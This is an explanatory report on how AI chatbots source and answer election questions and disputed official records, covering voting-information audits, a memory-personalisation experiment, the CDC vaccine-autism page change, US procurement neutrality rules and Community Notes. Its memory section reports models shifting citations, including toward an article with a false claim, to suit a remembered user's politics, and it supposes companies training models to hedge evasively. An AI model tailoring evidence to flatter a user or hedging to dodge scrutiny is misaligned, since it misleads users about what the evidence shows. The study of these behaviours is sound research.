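The June test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and online manipulation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni wrote 20 questions about voting in each of ten states and asked six models all of them in English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. For each state, fifteen questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail, and five were leading questions about disputed claims. All the models could search the web.

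The researchers used official websites to write a full answer to each routine question, including deadlines and exceptions, and compared the models' answers with it. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete.

| Model | Accurate and complete answers (English) | Government share of citations |
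|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 38% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | more than half |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | more than half |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than half |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than half |

The two most accurate models had the highest and the lowest share of government citations. Gemini cited more civic groups and commercial sites, but a voter still gets the right registration deadline if the cited source copied it correctly. The other four models cited mostly government sources and still did much worse. Six models are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that a high share of official citations is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy.

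Whether an answer cited anything mattered more than the mix of sources it cited. Only about a third of answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The model had probably answered from its training instead of searching, and so missed recent rule changes. Cost was also a better guide to answer quality than the mix of sources. Among the five models whose costs the researchers could record, the average cost per answer ranged from 1.7 cents (DeepSeek) to 17.5 cents (GPT-5.5), and the most expensive model was also the most accurate.

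Some errors arose because the current rule was hard to find. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the election to fix it, under a temporary law that covers 2026. Every model except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days. No model scored above 70% on Arizona, and only 23 points separated the best from the worst, which suggests a problem with the available sources. In Ohio, the best model scored 83% and the worst 30%, so the information was probably available and the weaker models failed to use it. Election offices can help prevent errors like those in Arizona by taking down old pages and PDFs, but they can't do much about errors like those in Ohio.

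These results may make the models look worse than they are in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, and asked each question only once per language. They also tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which can lack safeguards that companies add to their apps.

Still, the problem persisted in October. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's search summaries, and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. About 6% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. On these questions, Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate about one time in three, and ChatGPT's about one time in ten.

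OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but the chatbots can still use worse sources. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan of the Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from websites that appeared to contain AI-written text.

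### Disputed claims

The leading questions in ISD's test covered topics such as voting machines, ballot drop boxes and non-citizen voting. News media supplied 40% of the citations in the answers. Even for GPT-5.5, which relied on government sources more than any other model, those sources made up only 66% of citations in English, compared with 95% for routine questions. Muse Spark took a fifth of its citations from social media, nearly all of them from Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

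The shift away from official sources did not lead the models to repeat rumours. Their answers refuted the claim in 91% of cases in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it in only 1 or 2%. An AI model scored the answers, and the researchers checked a 5% sample by hand.

The shift matters because models move away from official sources on the questions where trust is most divided. Few people argue about when registration closes, but many doubt the vote count. AP-NORC found in 2026 that 32% of adults have little or no trust in government certifications of election results, and Republicans trust them less than Democrats do. But Republicans are also far more likely than Democrats to think the news media rarely or never base their reporting on facts. When a sceptical Republican asks whether a voting machine can flip a vote, a chatbot that relies on newspapers may answer correctly but cite sources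 that this reader is especially likely to reject.

An official source might do better, since Republicans became more confident in Maricopa County's count after its recorder explained the safeguards. But no published experiment seems to have compared the two.

Part of the shift is probably unavoidable. Election offices publish rules and results, while journalists and fact-checkers write about rumours, so a search for a rumour turns up news stories and fact-checks. The models did best on specific claims of past fraud, which the press had covered in depth, and worse on vaguer concerns. Some questions have no official answer. One was how many non-citizens vote in North Carolina without getting caught, and no agency can count undetected cases. A chatbot anchored to official records could report how many cases officials have found, but it would have to explain why that number doesn't answer the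 question.

Refuting a leading question isn't always right, either. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's mail ballots, in North Carolina. The state had a real case in its 9th congressional district in 2018 that led officials to order a new election. A hedged answer about North Carolina may be more accurate than a flat denial, because the official record partly supports the sceptic.

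A similar shift appears when people ask about candidates. Innovating for the Public Good tested questions that repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. On these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. The wording of the question drove the change, not the choice of chatbot. Because none of the attacks were on Republicans, the study can't show whether sources would shift the same way for both parties.

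### Sending voters to the state website

A chatbot can also direct users to an official source. States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested whether ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search do this. It collected 497 answers in six states in September and October 2025, and 402 more in three of those states in January and February 2026.

In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, and in the second round none did. The second round covered fewer states and more kinds of question, so the rounds aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

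Error rates evidently depend so much on the questions that no single figure describes how accurate chatbots are about elections. The February test found no errors, while ISD's test four months later found an error rate of 12%. ISD asked about finer points of law, such as who can witness an absentee ballot in Minnesota, in states it had picked partly because their rules had changed. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections.

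Accounts also differ on how often the answers pointed to the state's election website. The press release from States United (2026) says less than 50% of the time, while CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* says less than 40%. The full report gives 39.4% for ChatGPT and 55.6% for Google's written summaries, or about 45% for the two combined. The press release's figure is therefore right for the two products together but not for Google alone, and CyberScoop's is right only for ChatGPT.

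Both percentages include answers that mention the state website without linking to it. Direct links were less common, appearing in about 37% of ChatGPT's answers and about 31% of Google's. These estimates combine the report's separate figures for questions about polling places and for all other questions.

| | ChatGPT | Google's written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the state election website | 39% | 56% |
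| Linked directly to it | about 37% | about 31% |

When users asked for their nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the state website 88% of the time and Google mentioned it every time. Neither had the voter's address, so they could do little except refer people to the official lookup tool. On other questions, they could write a plausible answer without it, and often did.

When asked about candidates, by contrast, chatbots almost never linked to the state's election website, and ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers about races for governor. Arizona was the hardest state, with at least nine declared candidates and filing still open. A state's own list would have been more reliable, but it can change daily until filing closes, so an anchored answer would need to give the list's date.

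In early February, halfway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with plain lists of links. States United reports that mentions of the state website then fell to zero. People could still reach official pages through the lists, which averaged 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 in the summaries. In private browsing mode, about 1.6 of the listed links led to state government sites. But the lists had no text identifying which link came from the office responsible for the election.

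### Coverage against source quality

The Icelandic study, the only one of these studies from outside the United States, shows what a developer gains and loses by requiring vetted sources. Einarsson and colleagues wrote 287 questions based on the debate over Iceland's referendum on European Union talks. The system answered each question twice, once from the curated corpus of expert articles and once from open web search. Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. Einarsson and colleagues call the reviewers experts, though they were social science students with a background in European affairs.

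The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they checked (35%), usually as untrustworthy. The average answer cited nearly six sources, and reviewers flagged about one citation in ten. The rate for the curated corpus was 6%, but the comparison isn't fair because reviewers could flag those articles only for being out of date.

A better comparison uses the reviewers' judgments of whether each answer addressed the question and whether it was fit to publish with only minor edits. The results below combine the two judgments.

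| Out of 100 evaluations | Curated corpus | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question and needed minor edits at most | 42 | 66 |
| Answered the question but needed more work | 6 | 26 |
| Did not answer the question | 52 | 8 |

The curated corpus produced few flawed answers, mainly because it answered few questions. When it covered a question, 87% of its answers were publishable, compared with 72% for web search. The two were about equally accurate on facts.

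The choice between them depends on how much harm a flawed answer does. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0 and a flawed answer costs *h* points. Per 100 questions, web search gives about 24 more good answers than the curated corpus and 20 more flawed ones, so it comes out ahead when

> 24 > 20*h*, or *h* < 1.2

Web search is slightly better if a flawed answer does about as much harm as a good answer does good. A public body answering questions just before a referendum might reasonably consider a flawed answer more harmful than that and prefer the curated corpus. These numbers are rough because the reviewers did not check exactly the same questions for both designs. Adding newer articles to the corpus would also change the numbers by filling many of the gaps, but somebody has to write those articles and keep them current.

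Readers can't easily tell from the writing when an answer relies on weak sources. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question and read well about as often as those without one, with no statistically significant difference.

Giving the model a list of trusted sites raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Sites not on the list may still be good, so this measures how often the model followed the list rather than the quality of its sources. But a developer who promises that a chatbot relies on official records can't ensure that with an instruction alone.

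Small technical differences may matter more than the instruction. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source, did not appear in any of the 287 web answers in the main study. In a separate test of the list of trusted sites, with the same questions, the same model and a nearly identical prompt, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The test differed from the main study mainly in the format in which the software collected citations and in being run a few days apart. An audit of one version of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to which sources the next version will cite.

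The study also shows how quality control can look partisan. The outlets that reviewers flagged most, led by the broadcaster Útvarp Saga, had audiences that leaned right and nationalist. The reviewers' main objections were that sources were opinion pieces or partisan outlets, which are reasonable grounds for not relying on them for facts. But the researchers acknowledge that the reviewers might have had pro-EU views, and a loyal Útvarp Saga listener could easily see the flags as bias.

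A developer can choose official records by asking which public body is responsible for a fact, without ranking news outlets by trustworthiness. That rule is easier to defend to both sides, although someone who thinks the public body itself is biased won't accept it. Official records also cover fewer questions. In the Icelandic study, the curated corpus did worst on questions about the arguments over the referendum, leaving 59% of them unanswered. Government records would probably do no better on such questions.

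Developers can combine designs. Reviewers noticed that web answers sometimes cited a weak page when the service's own archive had a better article. The team had kept the archive off the list of preferred sites for the experiment, but suggests adding it in the public version. A voting chatbot could similarly look for an official record first, search the web only if it found none, and tell the user which source it used.

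### When the chatbot remembers the user's party

Many chatbots save facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. The audits above provide little evidence of how this affects answers, because they mostly tested chatbots that had no saved information about the user. States United did test a Google account with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites, but every answer that account received came after Google had switched to lists of links, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the account from that of the new format.

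*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), an audit from October 2026, isolates the effect of memory. Hagar asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, every model received the same ten search results: three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article that promoted a false or unsupported claim. In some of the 3,000 trials, the model also received a short note about the user, for example that they identify as a Republican.

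Hagar scored the political balance of the first three articles each answer cited:

> balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article scores −0.33. Without a note, the citations from all six models leaned left on average, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36.

The note that the user was a Republican moved the score to the right by 0.125. When an answer cites three articles, swapping a left-leaning one for a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.67, so the effect equals about one such swap in every five answers. All six models moved in the same direction, but the shift was statistically significant individually for only two, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left.

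The shift could make the sources more balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol started at −0.36 and moved by 0.24, so it would have given a Republican a more even mix than a user it had no information about.

Other notes had stronger or more worrying effects. Saying that the user liked a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Another note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It shifted citations to the right about as much as the Republican note did. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the article with the false claim from 24% to 54%, though some of those answers may have cited it to criticise the claim. The OpenAI models never cited these articles.

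Hagar's experiment shows that one remembered sentence can change which sources a person sees, even when the question and the search results are identical. It can't show whether a Republican would see fewer official records than a Democrat, because Hagar used research software instead of the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps and classified the articles by their publishers' political leaning.

That is a problem for a record that everyone is supposed to share. Two people who disagree about the economy can argue about the same unemployment rate only if their chatbots both show it to them. Memory can't easily change the figure, because only the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it. But memory could change whether the figure appears near the top of the answer and what appears beside it. One user might see a 4.0% unemployment rate next to an article about a strong job market, and another might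 see it next to one about people giving up looking for work.

Some personalisation of sources might help, because a reader who distrusts a federal agency may be more willing to believe its figure when a news outlet they like reports it. But if the chatbot cites only the outlet, the reader may never learn that the other side's figure comes from the same agency.

A developer could avoid this by having the system retrieve the official record before it uses its memory of the user, then show everyone the same figure, date and source. Memory could still affect the explanation that follows. To test this, researchers could repeat Hagar's experiment with an official record among the search results and compare how often it appears when the chatbot's memory identifies the user as a Republican or as a Democrat. Users can't make that comparison themselves, because each sees only one answer and often doesn't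 know what the chatbot has stored about them.

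## What should a chatbot say when the official record is disputed or changed for political reasons?

A chatbot can safely repeat what a public body has decided, but it should check what that body claims about the world. The difference rarely matters for a certified vote count. But after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, a chatbot that accurately cited the new page would have misled its users.

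### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told readers that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism (CIDRAP, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). It then called this "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link (Rudy, 2025, *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy*).

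The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk, although the text below it treated the question as open. KFF Health News says the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor.

Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department that oversees the CDC, told CBS News that studies had not "definitively ruled out" a link and that agencies had dismissed research into possible biological mechanisms. Medical associations and autism groups objected. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said the website now promoted false information (Patient Care Online, 2025). Sean O'Leary, who chairs the academy's infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he didn't know whether people could still trust the CDC. A joint statement from autism and disability organisations, AUCD's *Leading Autism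 and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), cited dozens of studies covering millions of people.

No study can rule out a very small effect of vaccines on autism, so it is more useful to ask how large an effect the studies could have missed. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. In that study, published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues estimated that children who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 0.93 times as likely to be diagnosed as children who had not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. If 100 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children have autism, that interval ranges from about 15 fewer cases to about 2 more per 10,000 vaccinated children.

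The health department's argument is partly sound. Children get the MMR vaccine at about age one or later, so the Danish study can't settle the question for every vaccine given to younger babies. But the CDC's new review of the MMR evidence left the study out, which is hard to defend.

In July 2026 the CDC changed the page again, and Cassidy agreed to support the president's nominee to run the agency. The page still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026). A month later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

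No published test appears to have compared chatbots' answers about vaccines and autism before and after the change. The closest baseline is a February 2025 audit of five chatbots on vaccines, cancer and three other health topics. Experts rated nearly half the answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), but that figure combines all five topics, and the models are now old.

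The change probably affected chatbots differently depending on where they got their facts. A chatbot that answered from its training would have kept repeating the old consensus, perhaps with a link to a CDC page that no longer supported it. One restricted to federal health websites would have found the new text, and one that searched the open web would have found the objections too. A chatbot that quoted the page verbatim could have given opposite answers depending on whether it quoted the heading or the paragraph below it. Researchers could still test this by giving one model the old page, the new page or both, and asking it the same question each time.

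### Argentina's inflation figures

The CDC changed its account of other people's research, whereas Argentina's government interfered with the inflation statistics themselves. In January 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. For years afterwards, official inflation was far lower than private estimates. In 2012 the official rate was about 11%, while private economists put it at about 25%.

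In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo checked official inflation rates against prices he collected from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate. In Argentina, it was nearly three times the official rate. The agreement in the other four countries makes it unlikely that the Argentine gap was a quirk of supermarket websites.

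People who needed a reliable figure for Argentine inflation turned to estimates from private consultancies. When the government fined several of these firms in 2011, opposition members of Congress began publishing an average of the private figures. *The Economist* stopped printing the official rate in 2012. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data, and lifted the censure in 2016 after a new government had rebuilt the price index.

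In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that Argentines mentally corrected for the bias in official inflation figures rather than believing or ignoring them. As a simplified example, someone who thinks true inflation is three times the official rate would take a rise in the official rate from 8% to 9% to mean that true inflation had risen from 24% to 27%. A falsified statistic can still be informative if its bias is steady and people know roughly how large it is.

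A chatbot restricted to official statistics in 2012 would have given Argentines a misleading inflation rate, even if it cited the source accurately. A better answer would have included both the official and private figures and explained why they differed. But the official figure would still have been the right one to use for some questions, such as how much the government owed on bonds linked to the official price index. Food assistance in the United States also depends on an official figure. Bauer, Donoghoe and colleagues, writing for Brookings after the dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner in August 2025, note that the official inflation rate determines each year's increase in benefits. If somebody falsified that rate, families would still be legally due the amount calculated from it, even though it would be wrong.

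Suppressed records are harder to handle than falsified ones. Bauer and colleagues also describe how the Trump administration took down climate data tools and thousands of government web pages. A chatbot can't cite a page that has disappeared, and its users may never learn it existed. An archived copy would help, as long as the chatbot gives the copy's date and mentions that the agency has withdrawn the page.

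### Four rules for a disputed record

The simplest rule is to defer to the body responsible for the record. The law gives that body the job, anyone can look up what it published, and the chatbot's developer doesn't have to take sides. There is also a democratic argument for deferring, since voters can eventually replace a government that publishes bad advice but not an AI company that quietly overrules it.

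A chatbot could instead defer to expert consensus. A government can replace the staff of one agency much more easily than it can change the minds of researchers around the world. When the CDC rewrote its page, the pediatricians' academy pointed to work by independent researchers in seven countries, whose results had not changed. But experts can all overlook the same thing, and their professional bodies sometimes recommend policies that depend on values as well as evidence.

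A chatbot could also report both the record and the dispute and let the reader decide. This is honest about the disagreement, and a reader who distrusts the agency may be more willing to consider its figure if the answer admits that others object. But objecting is easy, and if the chatbot reported every objection from a prominent politician, politicians could cast doubt on any statistic they chose.

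The last rule is to judge each claim by how somebody arrived at it and whether anyone has checked it independently. This is the only one of the four that could detect both a politically captured agency and a mistaken consensus. Cavallo used it in Argentina. But the rule gives the most power to the chatbot, which has to weigh the evidence correctly, and to the company that trained it.

| Rule | Certified vote count | Revised jobs figure | Changed vaccine schedule |
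|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the responsible body | Names the legal winner, but could miss a miscount | Gives the latest number, but could miss falsification | Gives the current advice, even if officials bypassed the science |
| Defer to expert consensus | Adds little, because experts don't certify elections | Adds little, because economists use the same data | Gives the medical associations' advice, including their value judgements |
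| Report the record and the dispute | Spreads baseless fraud claims | Puts an unsupported accusation beside the figure | Works if the answer explains the disagreement |
| Judge by method | Can weigh audits and recounts, but not on election night | Can use tax records, but they arrive months later | Can assess the evidence, but not which risks are acceptable |

The official process for counting votes has ways to handle serious disputes. In North Carolina's 2018 congressional race, for example, the state board of elections refused to certify the apparent winner. A chatbot that waited for certification would have avoided naming the wrong winner. It could also mention any ongoing recount or lawsuit without repeating every allegation on social media. Deferring to the responsible body fails only if that body gets the count wrong and no court or audit corrects it.

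Deferring to the official record also works for the jobs figure, provided the answer gives the date and mentions that revisions are routine. In August 2025 the president claimed that the figures were rigged. A chatbot that always reported both sides would have repeated that claim, but one that checked the method would have found no evidence of tampering. Bauer and colleagues report that William Beach, who ran the bureau during Trump's first term, also said the data were not rigged. If somebody did start falsifying the payroll count, it should eventually diverge from the tax records and private payroll data, much as Argentina's index diverged from supermarket prices.

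The childhood vaccine schedule is the hardest of the three. In January 2026 the CDC changed it to resemble Denmark's, apparently without its usual scientific review, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is fiercely critical of the administration. In March a federal court put the changes on hold (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026)), and the government appealed. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that Trump has since signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. The lawsuit was still going in October.

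A chatbot that deferred to the CDC would have changed its advice in January and then had to work out what the court had restored in March. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians stopped sending families to the CDC for information, and some began producing their own. But judging the recommendations by how they were made can't fully settle what the vaccine schedule should be. A Danish official pointed out that Denmark has free universal healthcare and lower rates of serious illness from some of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. The choice also depends on values, so a parent probably needs both recommendations and the reasons for each.

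### Combining the rules

No single rule handles all three cases, but each suits a particular kind of question. "Who won?" and "What does the CDC recommend?" ask what a public body decided, so the chatbot should defer. "Do vaccines cause autism?" asks about the world, so it should answer from the evidence and then report the agency's position. For example:

> Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. One followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no higher risk among those who had the MMR vaccine. Since November 2025, the CDC has treated the question as open on its website, arguing that studies have not ruled out a link. The American Academy of Pediatrics calls this false information.

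The answer states the official position, and the reader can check every sentence. But it puts the studies before the agency's position, which a reader who trusts the current CDC may see as bias. The answer also loses some of anchoring's main appeal, because the reader now has to trust the developer too. Deferring to the CDC would not have pleased everyone either, since about six in ten Americans in each party distrust federal information on vaccines.

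A developer could limit its own discretion by deferring to agencies' factual claims by default and publishing the conditions for an exception. Sensible conditions might be that an independent measure has diverged from the official one, an agency has skipped its own review procedure, or a court has suspended the decision. These conditions don't refer to any party or president, but the developer would also have to apply them consistently, whichever party is in power. People would reasonably suspect it of bias if every exception fell under Republican administrations.

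### The government as a judge of neutrality

The federal government also sets neutrality rules for the AI it buys, which gives it some influence over how chatbots describe its own records. The rules come from an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

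- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

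The last condition makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule, and the order lets companies comply by publishing documents such as the model's system prompt. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public. But a company that sells the government a version of its public model may find it easier to make one model that satisfies both the government and the public.

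In December, the Office of Management and Budget then issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

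Agencies that think they need more can request, for instance, the results of tests that give a model matching prompts from opposite political sides, or product features that make it cite its sources. They can also ask how the system prompt instructs the model to respond when reliable information is contradictory, which is the problem the CDC page creates. The guidance encourages anchoring only loosely, since it doesn't specify which sources a model should cite.

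### What changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a first draft in March, soon after the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and GSA removed the company from its contract programs. The draft would have required companies to allow any lawful government use of their AI, one of the conditions Anthropic had objected to, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic showed other companies what they could lose by refusing the government's terms, though it wasn't about political neutrality.

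GSA later dropped that condition. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that the June draft still required companies to develop and monitor their models in line with the "unbiased AI principles". The final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it omits the ban on building in partisan judgements and most references to those principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

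The clause still lets officials run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because the company broke its terms, the company may have to pay to remove the model, but GSA capped that cost at 25% of the order's value.

The executive order itself hasn't changed. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October, the day after the milder clause took effect, a Pentagon official reminded the military's buyers that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and sent them template contract language.

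None of these documents requires a model to agree with federal agencies. But suppose a department buys a chatbot, and an employee asks it whether vaccines cause autism. If it says the evidence shows no link, it follows the instruction to prioritise scientific inquiry but contradicts a federal website. An official could argue that it failed to acknowledge uncertainty, and could suspend the chatbot without settling who was right. No such case seems to have become public. A company is more likely to train its model to hedge on the subject so that the argument never arises, and that would be harder to detect.

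### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the executive order can point to real failures. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in pictures users requested. Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). A calmer argument is that a customer may decide what it buys, and that a government serving people of all parties shouldn't pay for a partisan product. Ordinary users in both parties also see a left-leaning slant in most major models.

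Critics mostly object to who decides what counts as neutral. The order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology, although researchers study both empirically. The Brennan Center (2025), a left-leaning legal institute, warned that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. In August 2026, a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that GSA's draft did not specify how to measure "objectivity" but let the government judge compliance using its own tests. A company might then adjust its model to suit whoever is in office.

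Hickok (2026) made nearly the opposite criticism of the December guidance. She thinks it is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. Both criticisms can be right, because a rule with vague standards may have little effect on a company the government likes and a large effect on one it dislikes.

The October changes answered some of these objections. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a member of EPIC's coalition, said the shorter clause offered less opportunity for political misuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a member, still worried that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

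GSA could reduce that worry by publishing its tests in advance and letting outsiders run them. That would make it harder for officials to decide afterwards that an unwelcome answer was ideological. A test based on balanced approval would go further by leaving the judgement to the public.

### What developers' own rules require

In their published rules for political answers, developers broadly agree that a chatbot shouldn't push its opinions on people, but they differ on how much it should trust authorities.

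| Developer | Published rule | What it suggests for the CDC page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | Describe significant views fairly, especially those with reliable sources, and give each attention in proportion to its support | Lead with the scientific consensus and mention the CDC's new position |
| Anthropic, constitution for Claude (January 2026) | Give balanced information on political questions, but follow the evidence even where official bodies disagree | Answer from the studies, even though the CDC disagrees |
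| Google, guidelines for the Gemini app | Offer a range of views when someone asks for an opinion on a contested subject | Unclear, because this is a factual question that has become political |
| xAI, instructions for Grok (May 2025) | Be sceptical and don't blindly defer to mainstream authority or the media | Unclear, because both the CDC and its critics are mainstream authorities |

None of these rules treats an official record as the final authority. Anthropic's comes closest to having a model judge claims by their method, and OpenAI's combines expert consensus with reporting the dispute. xAI's rule is the hardest to apply here because a model could use it to doubt either the CDC's new text or the decades of research that the text dismisses.

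A chatbot's owner can also easily override its written rules. In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. Brookings reports that the next day a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. Whichever answer is better, an owner who can change it overnight has more influence on what the chatbot says than its published principles do.

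Choosing different sources may not change a chatbot's politics much. Brookings gave political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network. The chatbot cited only a handful of conservative outlets, and the articles it cited often had little to do with the question. Its answers still came out left of centre, probably because the model behind it came from Perplexity.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models for political bias. Brookings complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the companies built the tests or whether anyone had audited them. Anthropic answered part of that complaint in November 2025 by releasing its test, which pairs matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the replies. Such a test can show whether a model argues equally well for both parties' health policies. To learn what a model does when an agency rewrites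 its account of the evidence, developers would need to add questions where the official page and the research disagree, including some where the official page favours Democrats.

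## Can other ways of presenting evidence win more trust across parties?

Some other ways of presenting evidence win modestly more trust across parties. Americans on the left and right trust a correction more when it explains what is wrong than when it is only a warning label, and conservatives trust liberal headlines slightly more after a language model has reframed them. Selecting notes that people with opposing views both find helpful works on many subjects, but it can leave readers with no correction on the most divisive claims. The evidence for using messengers from the reader's own party is mixed. Tailoring the sources to each reader has a clear drawback, and its benefit is unproven.

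### How Community Notes picks a note

Bridging means selecting content that people who usually disagree with each other rate highly. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints have found it helpful. Meta's Community Notes work in much the same way.

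Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind X's system. It predicts each rating by adding four terms:

> predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Leniency is how readily a rater calls notes helpful. Raters don't state their politics. The software gives every rater and note a viewpoint number, choosing the numbers that best reproduce past ratings. In practice, negative numbers go with left-leaning raters and positive ones with right-leaning raters.

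When a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's helpfulness score is the approval that remains after accounting for political sympathy and lenient raters. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X shows a note if this score is at least 0.4 and marks it "not helpful" if the score is below −0.05.

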